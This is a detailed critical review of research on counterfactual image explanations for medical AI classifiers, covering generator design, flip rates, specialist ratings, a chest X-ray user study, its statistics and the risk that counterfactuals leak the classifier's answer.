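Mertes and colleagues chose the weights 10, 1 and 1. These weights don't rank the terms by importance, because the cycle loss measures differences in brightness and the added loss measures differences in probability. Training ran for 20 passes through 10,403 X-rays. After training, producing a counterfactual for a new X-ray takes only one pass through the appropriate generator.

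### Exaggerated or minimal change

The target (0, 1) asks for an image that the classifier assigns to the other class with complete certainty. Mertes and colleagues mention (0.49, 0.51) as an alternative, which would ask for an image just across the decision boundary. The two targets reward very different pictures:

| Probabilities for the altered image (original class, other class) | Penalty with target (0, 1) | Penalty with target (0.49, 0.51) |
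|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.49, 0.51 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 0.02, 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.44 |

With the target (0, 1), the penalty keeps falling after the decision has changed, so training favours lungs that are much clearer or much cloudier than they need to be to change the decision. Mertes and colleagues wanted this because it lets people who don't know the fine details of an X-ray see what changed. They thought it might not suit experts, who could find the changes exaggerated. But in *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder*, Atad, Schinz and colleagues (2024) suggest that exaggerating a barely visible change in a vertebra in one of their images could guide a radiologist's attention. Neither group tested its view on experts.

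The exaggeration is a drawback for lay users too, who can see that cloudiness matters but not how small a change in it would have altered the classifier's answer. The slider in the experiment doesn't show this either, because it only blends the two pictures and doesn't mark where the answer would change.

A target near the decision boundary would bring the result closer to the smallest change that switches the predicted class, though a lay user might not notice that change. It would probably also fail to switch the class more often. An image with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 still belongs to the original class, yet its penalty under the target (0.49, 0.51) is only 0.0008, so training would do little to correct it. Mertes and colleagues did not test this version thoroughly.

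### How often the decision changes

To test the effect of the added loss, Mertes and colleagues generated a counterfactual for each of 2,972 test images and ran the classifier on the results. They did the same with a plain CycleGAN. The flip rate is the share of counterfactuals that changed the classifier's decision.

| Test images, by dataset label | Number | Flip rate, GANterfactual | Flip rate, plain CycleGAN |
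|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lungs | 1,770 | 99.77% | 34.58% |
| Lung opacity | 1,202 | 87.19% | 42.43% |
| All | 2,972 | 94.68% | 37.75% |

The plain CycleGAN failed on most images, so the added loss was necessary. GANterfactual still failed on about 4 of the normal X-rays and about 154 of those with opacity, or roughly one in eight of the X-rays with opacity. Mertes and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may arise because the generator can add cloudiness by covering the lung tissue, but has to invent the tissue underneath when it removes cloudiness.

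When the method fails, the altered lungs may look clearer even though the classifier still labels them pneumonia. A viewer who assumes the label has changed would wrongly conclude that this much clearing is enough to change it. A program can catch these failures by running the classifier on the altered image and withholding the image if the label is the same. But then about one in eight people with lung opacity, who have the most reason to want an explanation, would not get one.

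Another weakness of the flip rate is that it comes from the same classifier that guided the generator's training. A generator could combine a visible change with a faint pattern like the one in the pixel example, and the flip rate wouldn't show which of them changed the decision. Using other classifiers makes the test stricter. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) generated counterfactuals for images of tumour tissue and scored one set with three independently trained classifiers, all of which shifted in the intended direction. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) also uses separate classifiers to check that features such as the patient's sex and age stay the same when only another feature should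 change. Mertes and colleagues report neither kind of check.

### Diffusion models

Many newer generators for medical images use diffusion models instead of GANs. To train one, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. The trained network can then turn pure noise into a new image.

Ilanchezian and colleagues adapted this process to diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Their program adds noise to a patient's retinal photograph but stops halfway, which helps keep the result close to the original. It then removes the noise step by step. At each step, the diffusion model pushes the image towards a realistic retina, the classifier pushes it towards the other class, and a penalty pulls it back towards the original photograph.

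Unlike GANterfactual, this diffusion model is trained without the classifier, which is used only when generating a counterfactual. The method also explicitly compares the counterfactual with the original image, and the weight of this comparison is adjustable. However, it is slow, taking an average of 1.14 minutes per image.

Adjusting the weight shows how the two requirements pull against each other. Ilanchezian and colleagues tested three weights on 73 healthy and 100 diseased photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. Their counts give these flip rates:

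| Weight on staying close to the original | Flip rate, diseased to healthy | Flip rate, healthy to diseased |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 73.0% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 86.0% | 98.6% |
| 0.3 | 94.0% | 100% |

Removing disease was again harder than adding it. At a weight of 0.2, the program removed the diseased spots more completely but also heavily altered the blood vessels, so the picture no longer showed quite the same eye. The researchers chose a weight of 0.5, partly by visual judgement.

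A diffusion model alone does not prevent invisible changes. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore combined guidance from the ordinary classifier with guidance from an adversarially robust one, which was less accurate (90.0% against 92.4%). The resulting pictures are easier to read but depend partly on a classifier that did not make the decision.

Žigutytė and colleagues used a different method for tissue images. Their network compresses each image into 512 numbers and can redraw the image from them. The program shifts these numbers towards the other class by different amounts and redraws the image after each shift. The viewer sees a series of pictures in which, for example, the glands of a tumour gradually become more orderly. With the largest shifts, about 97% to 100% of the images changed class in the tasks on breast, lung and liver cancer. The researchers had chosen the range of shifts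 so that most images would change class.

Atad and colleagues, who trained a similar network on several kinds of scan, including 166,512 chest X-rays, move the image's numbers to the mirror position on the other side of the decision boundary. The farther the image was from the boundary, the larger the change. This target falls between the two that Mertes and colleagues considered.

### What specialists thought of the pictures

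Ilanchezian and colleagues asked six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers to find the generated image among three retinal photographs. They identified the diffusion images 36.3% of the time, while guessing would give 33.3%. In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether photographs showed diabetic retinopathy that needed referral, and were right on 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. This result is weaker than it appears because the researchers had picked generated images that more than five people had already taken for real, and each set contained only 20 images. Some of the raters across the two tests had also co-written the paper.

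The same method did less well on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists identified 66.7% of the generated healthy scans. The method filled the cavities left by disease with normal-looking tissue but did not restore the thickness of the layers.

In the pathology study, three pathologists and a trainee judged 300 images, half of them generated, and mistook 41.7% of the generated images for real ones. Pathologists listed the features that changed, which mostly matched those that distinguish the diseases. Some lung images kept features of the original cancer type after the classifier's prediction had changed. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may rely on other features. But a flaw in the generator could produce the same result, and a viewer can't tell which explanation is correct.

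Atad and colleagues had a clinician review a few examples, with mixed results. Some retinas became blurred as the disease disappeared, and one spinal disc that should have looked severely degenerated showed only slight damage. When the program made a vertebra look much healthier, a piece of lung appeared beside it. The researchers attribute this to fractures being uncommon higher up the spine, near the lungs, which led the model to associate lung with health. The image reveals this bias to a researcher but would probably confuse a patient.

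*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão and colleagues, 2026) erases lesions from mammograms by redrawing only the area inside a box that marks the lesion. This avoids unwanted changes to the rest of the breast, and a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated the results only slightly below real mammograms. But no classifier guides the redrawing. The pictures show what healthy tissue might look like there, which makes them useful as training data, but however realistic they are, they don't explain a particular classifier's decision because they don't show what would change it.

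These ratings all come from specialists or AI researchers. Ilanchezian and colleagues propose using their images in patient education but did not show them to patients. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest comparing their images with heatmaps as a next step, to make experts' reviews more efficient. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves to future work whether clinicians find its images useful. Mertes and colleagues did test their older GAN images with lay users, who predicted the classifier's decisions better with these images than with heatmaps.

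Errors in a generated image also affect lay users differently. An ophthalmologist who notices that a supposedly healthy retina has the wrong thickness can discount the error, but a patient would be more likely to take it as part of the explanation. In the retina study, the AI researchers, who had less experience with the diseases on the OCT scans, spotted significantly fewer of the generated scans than the ophthalmologists did.

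## The experiment that compared all three on chest X-rays

Mertes and colleagues ran an online experiment with three groups. One saw LRP heatmaps, another saw LIME heatmaps, and the third saw counterfactual X-rays from GANterfactual, a generator the team had built. The researchers predicted that the counterfactual group would do better than both heatmap groups on every measure, and they did not set out to compare LRP with LIME.

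### The classifier and the 12 X-rays

The X-rays came from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, a public dataset from the Radiological Society of North America. It contains 29,700 frontal chest X-rays from 26,600 patients, sorted into normal lungs, lungs with opacity (cloudy areas), and lungs that are abnormal but have no opacity. The researchers dropped the third category and any extra images of the same patient, which left 14,863 X-rays. They treated opacity as pneumonia, so the classifier only had to tell lungs with opacity from normal ones. That is easier than a radiologist's task, and probably also easier to explain with an image that adds or removes opacity.

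The classifier was an AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and it classified 91.7% of the test images correctly. Mertes and colleagues knew that others had built more accurate classifiers for similar tasks, but they did not try to improve theirs. They reasoned that understanding an AI includes understanding its mistakes, so a perfect classifier would have been a poor test.

Participants predicted the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays, which the researchers drew at random within certain constraints. The classifier had correctly detected pneumonia in three of them, missed it in three, correctly recognised healthy lungs in three, and mistaken healthy lungs for pneumonia in three. In each set of three, the classifier's confidence was about 0.8 for one X-ray, about 0.9 for another and about 1 for the third.

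The classifier answered "pneumonia" for six of the selected X-rays and "not pneumonia" for the other six, so a participant who always gave the same answer would score 50%. The classifier was right on exactly six, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray perfectly and assumed that the AI would agree would also score 50%. The few participants with healthcare experience therefore could not do well through medical knowledge alone.

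The 12 X-rays do not represent the classifier's usual behaviour. It was wrong on half of them, compared with about one in twelve in the test set, and none was a close decision. The article describes a single set of images, so everyone apparently saw the same ones. If so, the statistical tests indicate whether the results would hold for other people, but not for other X-rays. Two or three unusually clear counterfactuals would raise the whole group's average.

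### How the experiment ran

Mertes and colleagues recruited 122 people through the crowdwork platform Clickworker. They had calculated that they needed 111, or 37 in each group. They excluded four people who never looked at the explanations or whose answers showed no serious engagement. The remaining 118 were aged 18 to 67, with an average of 38.5, and included 63 men, 53 women and two non-binary people. The eight with healthcare experience and the 43 with AI experience were evenly spread across the groups.

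After a short tutorial, participants had to pass a quiz with questions such as "What do green areas in images tell you?" They then went through the same steps for each X-ray:

1. They could move the slider between the original X-ray and its explanation.
2. They said whether they themselves would diagnose pneumonia, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.
3. They predicted whether the AI would diagnose pneumonia, rated their confidence again, and could add a reason.
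4. The program told them what the AI had decided.

The researchers added the second step after their 10-participant pilot study. The article gives no results for these diagnoses, although they could have shown how often participants still assumed that the AI agreed with them.

The feedback in the last step let participants learn how the AI behaved, but the procedure did not give them the correct diagnosis. They couldn't find out that the AI was wrong on half the X-rays unless they could read X-rays themselves. The feedback also gave participants a chance to improve as they went, but Mertes and colleagues report only overall averages, so the early predictions, made with little feedback, can't be compared with the later ones.

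Participants earned a bonus if they predicted at least two thirds of the AI's decisions correctly. For all 12 X-rays, that means eight correct predictions, which someone guessing at random would reach about 19% of the time. The program recorded whether people moved the slider, and the researchers discarded any prediction made without moving it. Someone who didn't move the slider for four X-rays was scored on their average over the other eight. Every prediction that counted therefore came from someone who had at least seen the explanation, but some people were scored on fewer images, perhaps with an unequal mix of the two answers.

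### The heatmap settings

For LRP, the researchers combined the z-rule with the α1β0-rule, following an overview of the method. For LIME, they divided the X-rays into superpixels with SLIC, because Schallner and colleagues had found that it worked well in a similar medical task. They displayed five superpixels and kept the default values for the other settings.

Leaving out the evidence against a class was sensible for beginners after the confusion in the pilot study, but it means the experiment compares counterfactuals with simplified heatmaps. A two-colour heatmap with a longer tutorial might do better, or might still confuse people.

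### Predictions and descriptions

For each measure, Mertes and colleagues first used an analysis of variance to test whether the three groups differed at all. This test produces a number called F, which grows as the group averages move apart relative to the scatter within the groups. The researchers then compared the counterfactual group with each heatmap group. Each comparison has a t-value and a p-value. The t-value is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary by chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect. Making several comparisons raises the odds that one will look significant by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards with the Holm correction. A result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

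The table shows the effect size d for each comparison. Every significant difference favoured the counterfactual group. The article gives no effect size for the three non-significant comparisons, so the values marked "about" or "under" are estimates from the t-values.

| Measure | Counterfactual against LRP | Counterfactual against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Correct descriptions of the AI | 0.85 | 0.66 |
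| Explanation satisfaction | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Self-efficacy | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Confidence in predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Trust | 0.58 | not significant (under 0.1) |
| Less anger | 0.83 | not significant (about 0.4) |
| More relaxation | 0.96 | not significant (about 0.5) |
| More happiness | no significant difference between the groups | no significant difference between the groups |

The effect on predictions is by far the largest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.47 means that about 93% of the counterfactual group did better than the average person in the LRP group. The groups were small, at about 39 people each, but a rough 95% confidence interval for d runs from 1.0 to 2.0, so the true effect on these X-rays is very probably large. The F-value of 30.18 implies that the type of explanation accounts for about 34% of the variation in prediction scores, compared with 9% for satisfaction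 and 6% for trust.

Mertes and colleagues show the group averages only in charts and give no numbers for them in the text. The effect size allows a rough estimate of how many more X-rays the counterfactual group predicted correctly. When people guess on 12 questions with two possible answers, their scores have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the scores within each group varied by about that much, a d of 1.47 would be a gap of about 21 points, or two to three X-rays out of 12. The real spread may have been larger or smaller. Without the averages, readers of the text also can't tell whether the heatmap groups did better than guessing.

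Raters scored each person's written description of the AI from 0 to 2, mainly for mentioning cloudiness and clarity. The counterfactual group also did better on this measure, but the difference was about half as large as for the predictions. This may be because the scale was too coarse to register small differences in understanding, or because some people learned to predict the AI without being able to say what it was responding to.

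### Confidence and self-efficacy

People in the counterfactual group were more confident in their predictions, but the difference appeared only for correct predictions. The researchers take this as a sign that the group's confidence was justified, although they say it needs further investigation. The counterfactual group made fewer wrong predictions, so there is less evidence about its confidence in those.

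Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do something. Mertes and colleagues measured it with a single question, asking how sure people were that such explanations would enable them to recognise pneumonia in future. The counterfactual group gave higher ratings than both heatmap groups, and the researchers present this as a success of the explanations.

The question was about detecting pneumonia, but participants had practised predicting the answers of an AI that was wrong on half the X-rays. A participant who had learned to predict all 12 answers and used them as diagnoses would have missed pneumonia three times and diagnosed it in healthy lungs three times. Nobody told participants the correct diagnoses, so the higher ratings may partly reflect confidence in a skill they did not have.

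### Trust and emotions

Mertes and colleagues write in their abstract that counterfactuals led to significantly better results than both LIME and LRP for mental models, explanation satisfaction, trust, emotions and self-efficacy. The results section supports this for LRP, except that happiness did not differ. For LIME, it supports the claim for mental models, satisfaction and self-efficacy, but not for trust or emotions. The article's conclusion is more accurate because it mentions only LRP when discussing trust, anger and relaxation.

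Some of the non-significant comparisons with LIME may well reflect real differences that the study was too small to confirm. The estimated differences in anger and relaxation favour the counterfactuals, with d at about 0.5. With groups of this size, a test would detect a true effect of 0.5 only about 60% of the time, even without the Holm correction. For relaxation, the t-value of −2.12 would have been significant without the correction, according to a footnote in the published article by Mertes and colleagues.

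For trust, the article reports t = −0.29 and p = 0.07, which can't both be right. With 118 participants in three groups, a t of −0.29 gives a p-value of about 0.77, which would mean that trust in the two groups was almost identical. A p-value of 0.07 would suggest that counterfactuals narrowly missed a significant advantage.

The other printed numbers help to decide between them. For three groups of about equal size, F is roughly the sum of the three squared t-values, divided by three. The counterfactual group differed from the LRP group by a t of 2.56 and from the LIME group by 0.29, so LIME and LRP should differ by about 2.56 − 0.29 = 2.27. This gives

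F ≈ (2.56² + 0.29² + 2.27²) / 3 = 3.93

and the article reports 3.89. If 0.07 were the correct p-value, t would have to be between about 1.8 and 2.1, depending on the correction, and F would be between about 3.5 and 3.8. For the article's other measures, the same calculation comes within about 1% of the printed F, so the t-value is probably correct and the p-value a misprint. The discussion section points the same way, since it describes trust in the LIME group as being on a similar level to trust in the counterfactual group.

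Other versions of the study don't correct the error. The preprint, *This is not the Texture you are looking for!* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2020), has the same pair of numbers, along with some slips that the published article fixed. For example, it gives the t-value for predictions against LIME as −0.92 instead of −6.92, so a similar slip could plausibly have turned 0.77 into 0.07. It also lists a large effect of 0.86 for the difference in anger between the counterfactual and LIME groups, which does not fit the small t-value beside it. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Generative Adversarial Networks to Improve, to Explain, and to Interact* (Mertes, 2025), repeats the trust result unchanged.

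If the LIME group really did trust the AI almost as much as the counterfactual group did, that is worrying, because the LIME group predicted the AI's decisions much less well and described the AI less accurately. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME group's trust might not have been justified. They leave it to later work to check whether people who predicted the AI better also trusted it more.

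The counterfactual group's trust was probably not justified either. The AI was right no more often than a coin toss on the X-rays that participants saw, and they did not know this. Their trust ratings could reflect how sensible the explanations looked or how well their own predictions had gone, but hardly how accurately the AI diagnosed. Higher trust than in the LRP group is therefore not an advantage in itself.

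The results for emotions are similarly ambiguous. The experiment shows only that the counterfactual group was more relaxed and less angry than the LRP group, though Mertes and colleagues write that counterfactuals promote relaxation and reduce anger. In his thesis, Mertes suspects that people became frustrated with explanations they did not fully understand. If he is right, the groups differed in anger because LRP increased it, not because counterfactuals reduced it.

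### Why counterfactuals might have done better

Mertes and colleagues attribute their results to the fact that cloudiness is a texture, while heatmaps show location. A heatmap marks similar places whether the lungs are cloudy or clear, without showing how much cloudiness the classifier detected there. A counterfactual gives some indication of the amount because it visibly adds or removes cloudiness.

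The written descriptions fit this explanation. People in the heatmap groups often named organs or regions instead of cloudiness. One wrote that "the Abdomen seems to be an area of focus", another listed the spine, heart, abdomen and armpits, and a third thought the AI needed to see "the green near the bottom of the chest" to predict healthy lungs. These people had read the heatmaps as instructed and reported where the colour was, but they could not work out from this what the AI was detecting.

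The explanation is plausible, but one experiment on one task cannot confirm it. The pictures differed in other ways that might matter. A counterfactual looks like an ordinary X-ray, while a heatmap covers parts of it with colour and needs a key. The generator also exaggerated the changes so that beginners could see them easily, and the heatmaps were not made easier to read in a comparable way. A better test would use a classifier that responds to location, such as one that checks whether a feeding tube ends in the right place. If the explanation is correct, the advantage of counterfactuals should shrink or disappear on that task. Mertes and colleagues recommend their method for tasks in which texture defines the classes.

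Mertes later pointed out that a counterfactual can leave out factors that influenced a decision. If an AI decides whether a person is creditworthy, a counterfactual may show that a higher income would have changed the decision, but this does not rule out that skin colour also played a part. Similarly, an X-ray counterfactual with clearer lungs shows that clearing them was enough to change the classifier's answer, but not that the classifier did not use the patient's armpits or a hospital's marker in the corner. The written test rewarded people for mentioning cloudiness and clarity, so it did not measure whether they knew what the classifier did not use.

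### Other limits, and the search for a second study

Mertes and colleagues also list some practical limits. Their generator translates between two classes, so a classifier with k classes needs a separate pair of generators for every pair of classes, or k(k − 1)/2 pairs in total. A skin classifier with seven diagnoses would need 21 pairs, and someone would still have to decide which of the six alternative diagnoses to show the patient. Another limit is that the method works on two-dimensional images, while much medical data, such as MRI scans, is three-dimensional.

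The study did not measure the quality of the counterfactual images, so it is unclear how much the findings depend on this generator. Mertes says this was intentional, because the aim was to compare the concepts behind the explanations, not to produce the best possible pictures. Sharper images might have helped participants more, and images with more errors might have removed the advantage.

The preprint, the article and the thesis all report the same 118 participants, so they count as one piece of evidence. In the thesis, Mertes calls the study the first extensive comparison of counterfactual images of this kind with attribution methods. Later work has used parts of the experiment without repeating it. For example, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* compares its own generator with two existing ones, including GANterfactual, but has no heatmap groups.

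The closest medical study, *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), also used chest X-rays and compared counterfactuals with traditional heatmaps. Two radiologists looked at 240 X-rays and rated their confidence in the model's predictions. Radiologists already know what pneumonia looks like, so their ratings can't show whether counterfactuals would help a lay person learn this.

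## Why the prediction task may have favoured counterfactuals

In the chest X-ray experiment, counterfactuals had their largest advantage, a d of about 1.5, when participants predicted the classifier's answers. This advantage could also be due to answer leakage, where an explanation gives away the decision, so people can predict it without understanding how the classifier reached it. The classifier had only two classes, and a counterfactual image belongs to the one it did not choose, so anyone who could tell which class the altered X-ray belonged to could work out the classifier's answer by elimination.

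Mertes and colleagues do not raise this possibility in their discussion or limitations. The argument is an inference from the study's design, and the published results don't show how many participants worked this way.

### Reading the answer from the direction of change

If the lungs turn cloudy when a participant moves the slider, the altered X-ray is the pneumonia version, so the classifier must have labelled the original "not pneumonia". If the lungs clear, it must have labelled the original "pneumonia". Participants who don't know that cloudiness indicates pneumonia can learn the link from feedback, because the program gives the classifier's decision after each X-ray. They then only need to remember which change went with which decision.

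The table shows the score from applying this rule to the 12 X-rays, alongside the score of someone who diagnoses every patient correctly and assumes the classifier agrees.

| X-rays | Classifier's answer | Change in the counterfactual | Correct by following the change | Correct by perfect diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 with pneumonia, detected | pneumonia | lungs clear | 3 | 3 |
| 3 with pneumonia, missed | not pneumonia | lungs cloud over | 3 | 0 |
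| 3 healthy, recognised | not pneumonia | lungs cloud over | 3 | 3 |
| 3 healthy, mistaken for pneumonia | pneumonia | lungs clear | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | 12 | 6 |

Guessing also gives 6 on average. The rule works even on the classifier's mistakes, which should be the hardest answers to predict. When the classifier misses a case of pneumonia, the counterfactual makes the cloudy lungs cloudier, and the participant can answer "not pneumonia" without noticing that the patient is ill.

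The real maximum may be slightly below 12. The article doesn't report whether all 12 counterfactuals changed the classifier's decision, and some changes may have been hard to see. Even a counterfactual that doesn't change the decision can reveal the answer, though, if the lungs become visibly clearer or cloudier.

Leakage could produce the whole effect even if many participants never noticed it. If a little under 60% of the counterfactual group followed the rule perfectly, and everyone else in all three groups guessed, the counterfactual group would average about 9.4 correct answers and the effect size would reach 1.47. Real behaviour was surely less tidy, but if this idea is right, individual scores should cluster near 12 and around 6. The article reports only group averages, so this can't be checked.

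### Leakage from heatmaps and written explanations

Heatmaps can leak answers too. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examined attribution methods that explain one class at a time, including LIME. These methods give low scores to evidence against the class, so showing only the highest-scoring parts can make the class look more likely than it is. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's chance of returning to hospital is 55%, but appears to be 80% if the explanation omits "denies" from "denies chest pain". The three-patch LIME example contains a small leak of this kind. The classifier gave pneumonia a probability of 0.90 for the whole X-ray, but 0.95 when only patches A and B, the two that LIME would highlight, were visible.

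Jethani and colleagues tested the idea on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. They trained a second model to classify incomplete inputs, then gave it only the parts that each method scored highest for the true class. With many of the methods, this model assigned the true class a higher likelihood than it did with the complete input. The experiments had no human participants, and the researchers left the effect on people's decisions to future work.

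Mertes and colleagues may therefore also have leaked some information to the heatmap groups by hiding negative evidence. But a person can use that information only by recognising cloudiness in the highlighted patches, which a radiologist could do but most of the participants probably could not. Anyone who can see a lung become lighter or darker can use the information leaked by a counterfactual.

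Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a correction for leakage in written explanations. They mainly used a language model in place of a human predictor. An explanation counts as leaking if the predictor can name the answer from the explanation alone, without the original question. The researchers separate leaking from non-leaking items and calculate

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

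LAS₀ is the average improvement from adding explanations to the question on the non-leaking items, and LAS₁ is the same average for the leaking items. An item scores 1 if the predictor is right only with the explanation, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise.

The correction can reverse a ranking. On a set of common-sense questions, the predictor reached 92.3% accuracy with explanations from one language model and 90.1% with explanations written by people. After the correction, the model's explanations scored −1.3 percentage points and the human ones scored 14.7.

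This correction would not work for the X-ray experiment because it requires both items that leak and items that don't. With two classes and working counterfactuals, almost every item leaks. Researchers would have to prevent the leak when they design the experiment.

Leakage may also have affected the satisfaction ratings. When Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations, whether an explanation leaked the answer was the best predictor of a high rating, better than whether it helped. This may not apply to X-rays, because a written explanation can state the answer outright, whereas a counterfactual image shows the opposite answer, which the viewer must reverse.

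### Whether people use the leak

The Augsburg group behind the X-ray experiment later ran a study in which counterfactuals could reveal the classifier's decision in much the same way. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) asked 131 young adults at a university to predict whether a classifier would label pictures of shoes as ankle boots or sneakers. The classifier was wrong on four of the eight pictures. The researchers checked that every counterfactual changed the decision, so participants could have predicted all eight labels correctly by noting which way the picture had changed. They also told participants what a counterfactual was and included a group that saw no explanations.

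The counterfactual group did not do significantly better than the group without explanations (d = 0.28, p = 0.258). The 95% confidence interval for d is roughly −0.2 to 0.8, which is compatible with a moderate benefit but not with one as large as the difference in the X-ray experiment. Most participants evidently did not use the leak to predict every answer. This result is the best available evidence that a leak does not automatically produce high scores.

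The shoe counterfactuals may have been harder to read, though. The shoe generator had to keep them as close as possible to the originals, whereas the X-ray generator exaggerated the change. Some people may also have forgotten that a counterfactual shows the opposite class, and answered "ankle boot" when the slider added a boot shaft.

Another group in the shoe study saw alterfactual images, which change irrelevant features as much as possible without changing the classifier's output. This group did significantly better on the prediction task than the group without explanations (d = 0.79) and the counterfactual group (d = 0.51). Mertes and colleagues conclude that alterfactuals improved people's understanding of individual decisions.

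Leakage could also explain this result. Training pushed each alterfactual to look like a real example of the class the classifier had chosen. If the classifier mistook a sneaker for a boot, the alterfactual might look more like a boot, and the viewer could see the classifier's answer in the image without reversing anything. This interpretation fits the finding that the groups did not differ in how well they judged which features mattered to the classifier. But people who saw no explanations already judged the features well, so there was little room for improvement.

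The group's earlier study, *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), used a hard-coded classifier and mock-up explanations, and had the opposite results. According to the 2024 paper, alterfactuals in that study improved knowledge of the features but had no substantial effect on predictions. Success on one measure therefore can't be taken as evidence of success on the other.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) removed the leak by testing people on different examples from the ones they had seen explained. The study used film reviews and tables of personal data, and recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One of the explanations resembles a counterfactual, in that it changes an input step by step until the classifier's answer switches. After people had studied these explanations, their accuracy in predicting the classifier's answers on new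 examples changed by −0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −13 to 11. The result provides no evidence of a benefit but is too imprecise to rule one out, and people may learn less from an edited sentence than from an altered image.

### What the written descriptions can show

After the predictions, participants in the X-ray experiment described what the AI relied on, and the counterfactual group did better at this too. This counts against the leakage argument, because nobody can answer an open question by elimination. Knowing the direction of change is also part of understanding a classifier. A person who has learned that added cloudiness would turn "not pneumonia" into "pneumonia" knows something about the classifier that a heatmap doesn't show.

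Hase and colleagues agree that an explanation that leaks the answer isn't necessarily a bad one. They estimate that about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset, and 97% in another, leaked it. The leak is a flaw in the test rather than in the counterfactual, because in ordinary use the program would display its answer beside the explanation and the leak would do no harm.

How far the descriptions support this reply depends on how they were scored. Raters gave an answer about pneumonia one point if it contained at least one idea related to opacity, such as white colour or lung shadows. They gave an answer about healthy lungs one point if it mentioned clarity, black colour or the absence of shadows. They gave half a point for contrast or clear edges and nothing for anything else. Two raters applied these rules consistently, disagreeing on only 21 of the 236 answers, which a third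 rater settled.

It is less certain that the answer key was right. Mertes and colleagues treated opacity as the correct answer because the classifier had learned from a dataset in which opacity defined the pneumonia class. That definition doesn't establish which features the classifier uses. It could have reached its accuracy partly through other features that tend to accompany opacity in the dataset.

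The counterfactuals can't show whether the classifier relied mainly on cloudiness, because the training also pushed them to resemble real X-rays from the other class. Cloudiness would probably have changed even if the classifier relied largely on something else. The plain CycleGAN, trained without the classifier, didn't change the classifier's decision for most images. It may have altered the cloudiness too little, or the classifier may have depended on more than cloudiness. The article doesn't report measurements that would distinguish these possibilities.

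The dataset's labels therefore shaped both the counterfactual images and the answers used to score participants. A participant who described how the lungs changed would earn full marks, whether or not the classifier relied on that change.

Under the same key, participants in the heatmap groups may have lost points for reading their heatmaps correctly. Those who named areas such as the spine and armpits earned no points for doing so. If the heatmaps were accurate, the classifier did use those areas and the answer was correct, and even if the heatmaps were misleading, the participants had read them correctly. A low score would therefore not show that a participant had failed to understand the explanation.

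Even so, opacity probably influenced the classifier strongly, because it defines the class and the classifier is usually right. The descriptions still count in favour of counterfactuals, but less than they would if someone had tested what the classifier used.

### Other weak points and their likely effects

Without a group that saw no explanations, we can't tell whether counterfactuals improved predictions or heatmaps made them worse, perhaps by drawing people's attention to irrelevant areas. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) shows why this baseline matters. Participants saw 20 reviews with a model's decisions and then predicted its decisions for 10 new ones, all without explanations. Their accuracy was already quite high. The X-ray task was probably harder without explanations, since half the classifier's answers were wrong, but participants could still have learned something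 from the feedback.

Removing the negative evidence gave the heatmap groups less information, which could have widened the gap, but it also avoided the confusion seen in the pilot study, which could have narrowed it.

The researchers also discarded predictions from trials in which the participant hadn't moved the slider, which favours whichever explanation helps more. Suppose one person predicts 90% correctly with a counterfactual and guesses without it, while another guesses with or without a heatmap. If both skip the slider on four of the 12 X-rays, discarding those trials raises the first person's expected score from 77% to 90% and leaves the second person's at 50%. The article doesn't report how many trials the researchers dropped, so the effect may have been negligible.

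Two statements are a limited measure of trust, though Mertes and colleagues cite advice that one or two are enough when people have no experience with a system. A short questionnaire gives noisier scores, which makes real differences harder to detect but doesn't favour counterfactuals. Leakage is more likely to have favoured them, if success at the predictions raised people's ratings.

Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses. Those who followed the direction of change did not need them, because that rule requires only the classifier's answers. The heatmap groups were at a greater disadvantage, because knowing the diagnoses might have helped them notice that the classifier tended to make mistakes when certain areas were highlighted. In the shoe study, participants received both the correct label and the classifier's answer after each prediction.

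The experiment used one dataset and one classifier, and Mertes and colleagues chose pneumonia partly because they expected heatmaps to explain it poorly. Pneumonia is therefore a fair test of their theory about textures, but the results probably overstate the average advantage of counterfactuals across medical tasks. A different classifier trained on the same X-rays might rely on other features, which would change both the heatmaps and the counterfactuals.

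### A design that would separate understanding from leakage

The most direct remedy is to remove the explanations before the test. Hase and Bansal first showed people 16 examples with the classifier's answers and asked them to predict its answers for new ones. They then showed the same 16 examples again with explanations and repeated the test. With X-rays, a participant who had only learned to read the slider would drop to about 50% without it, while one who had learned how the classifier responds to cloudiness could do better.

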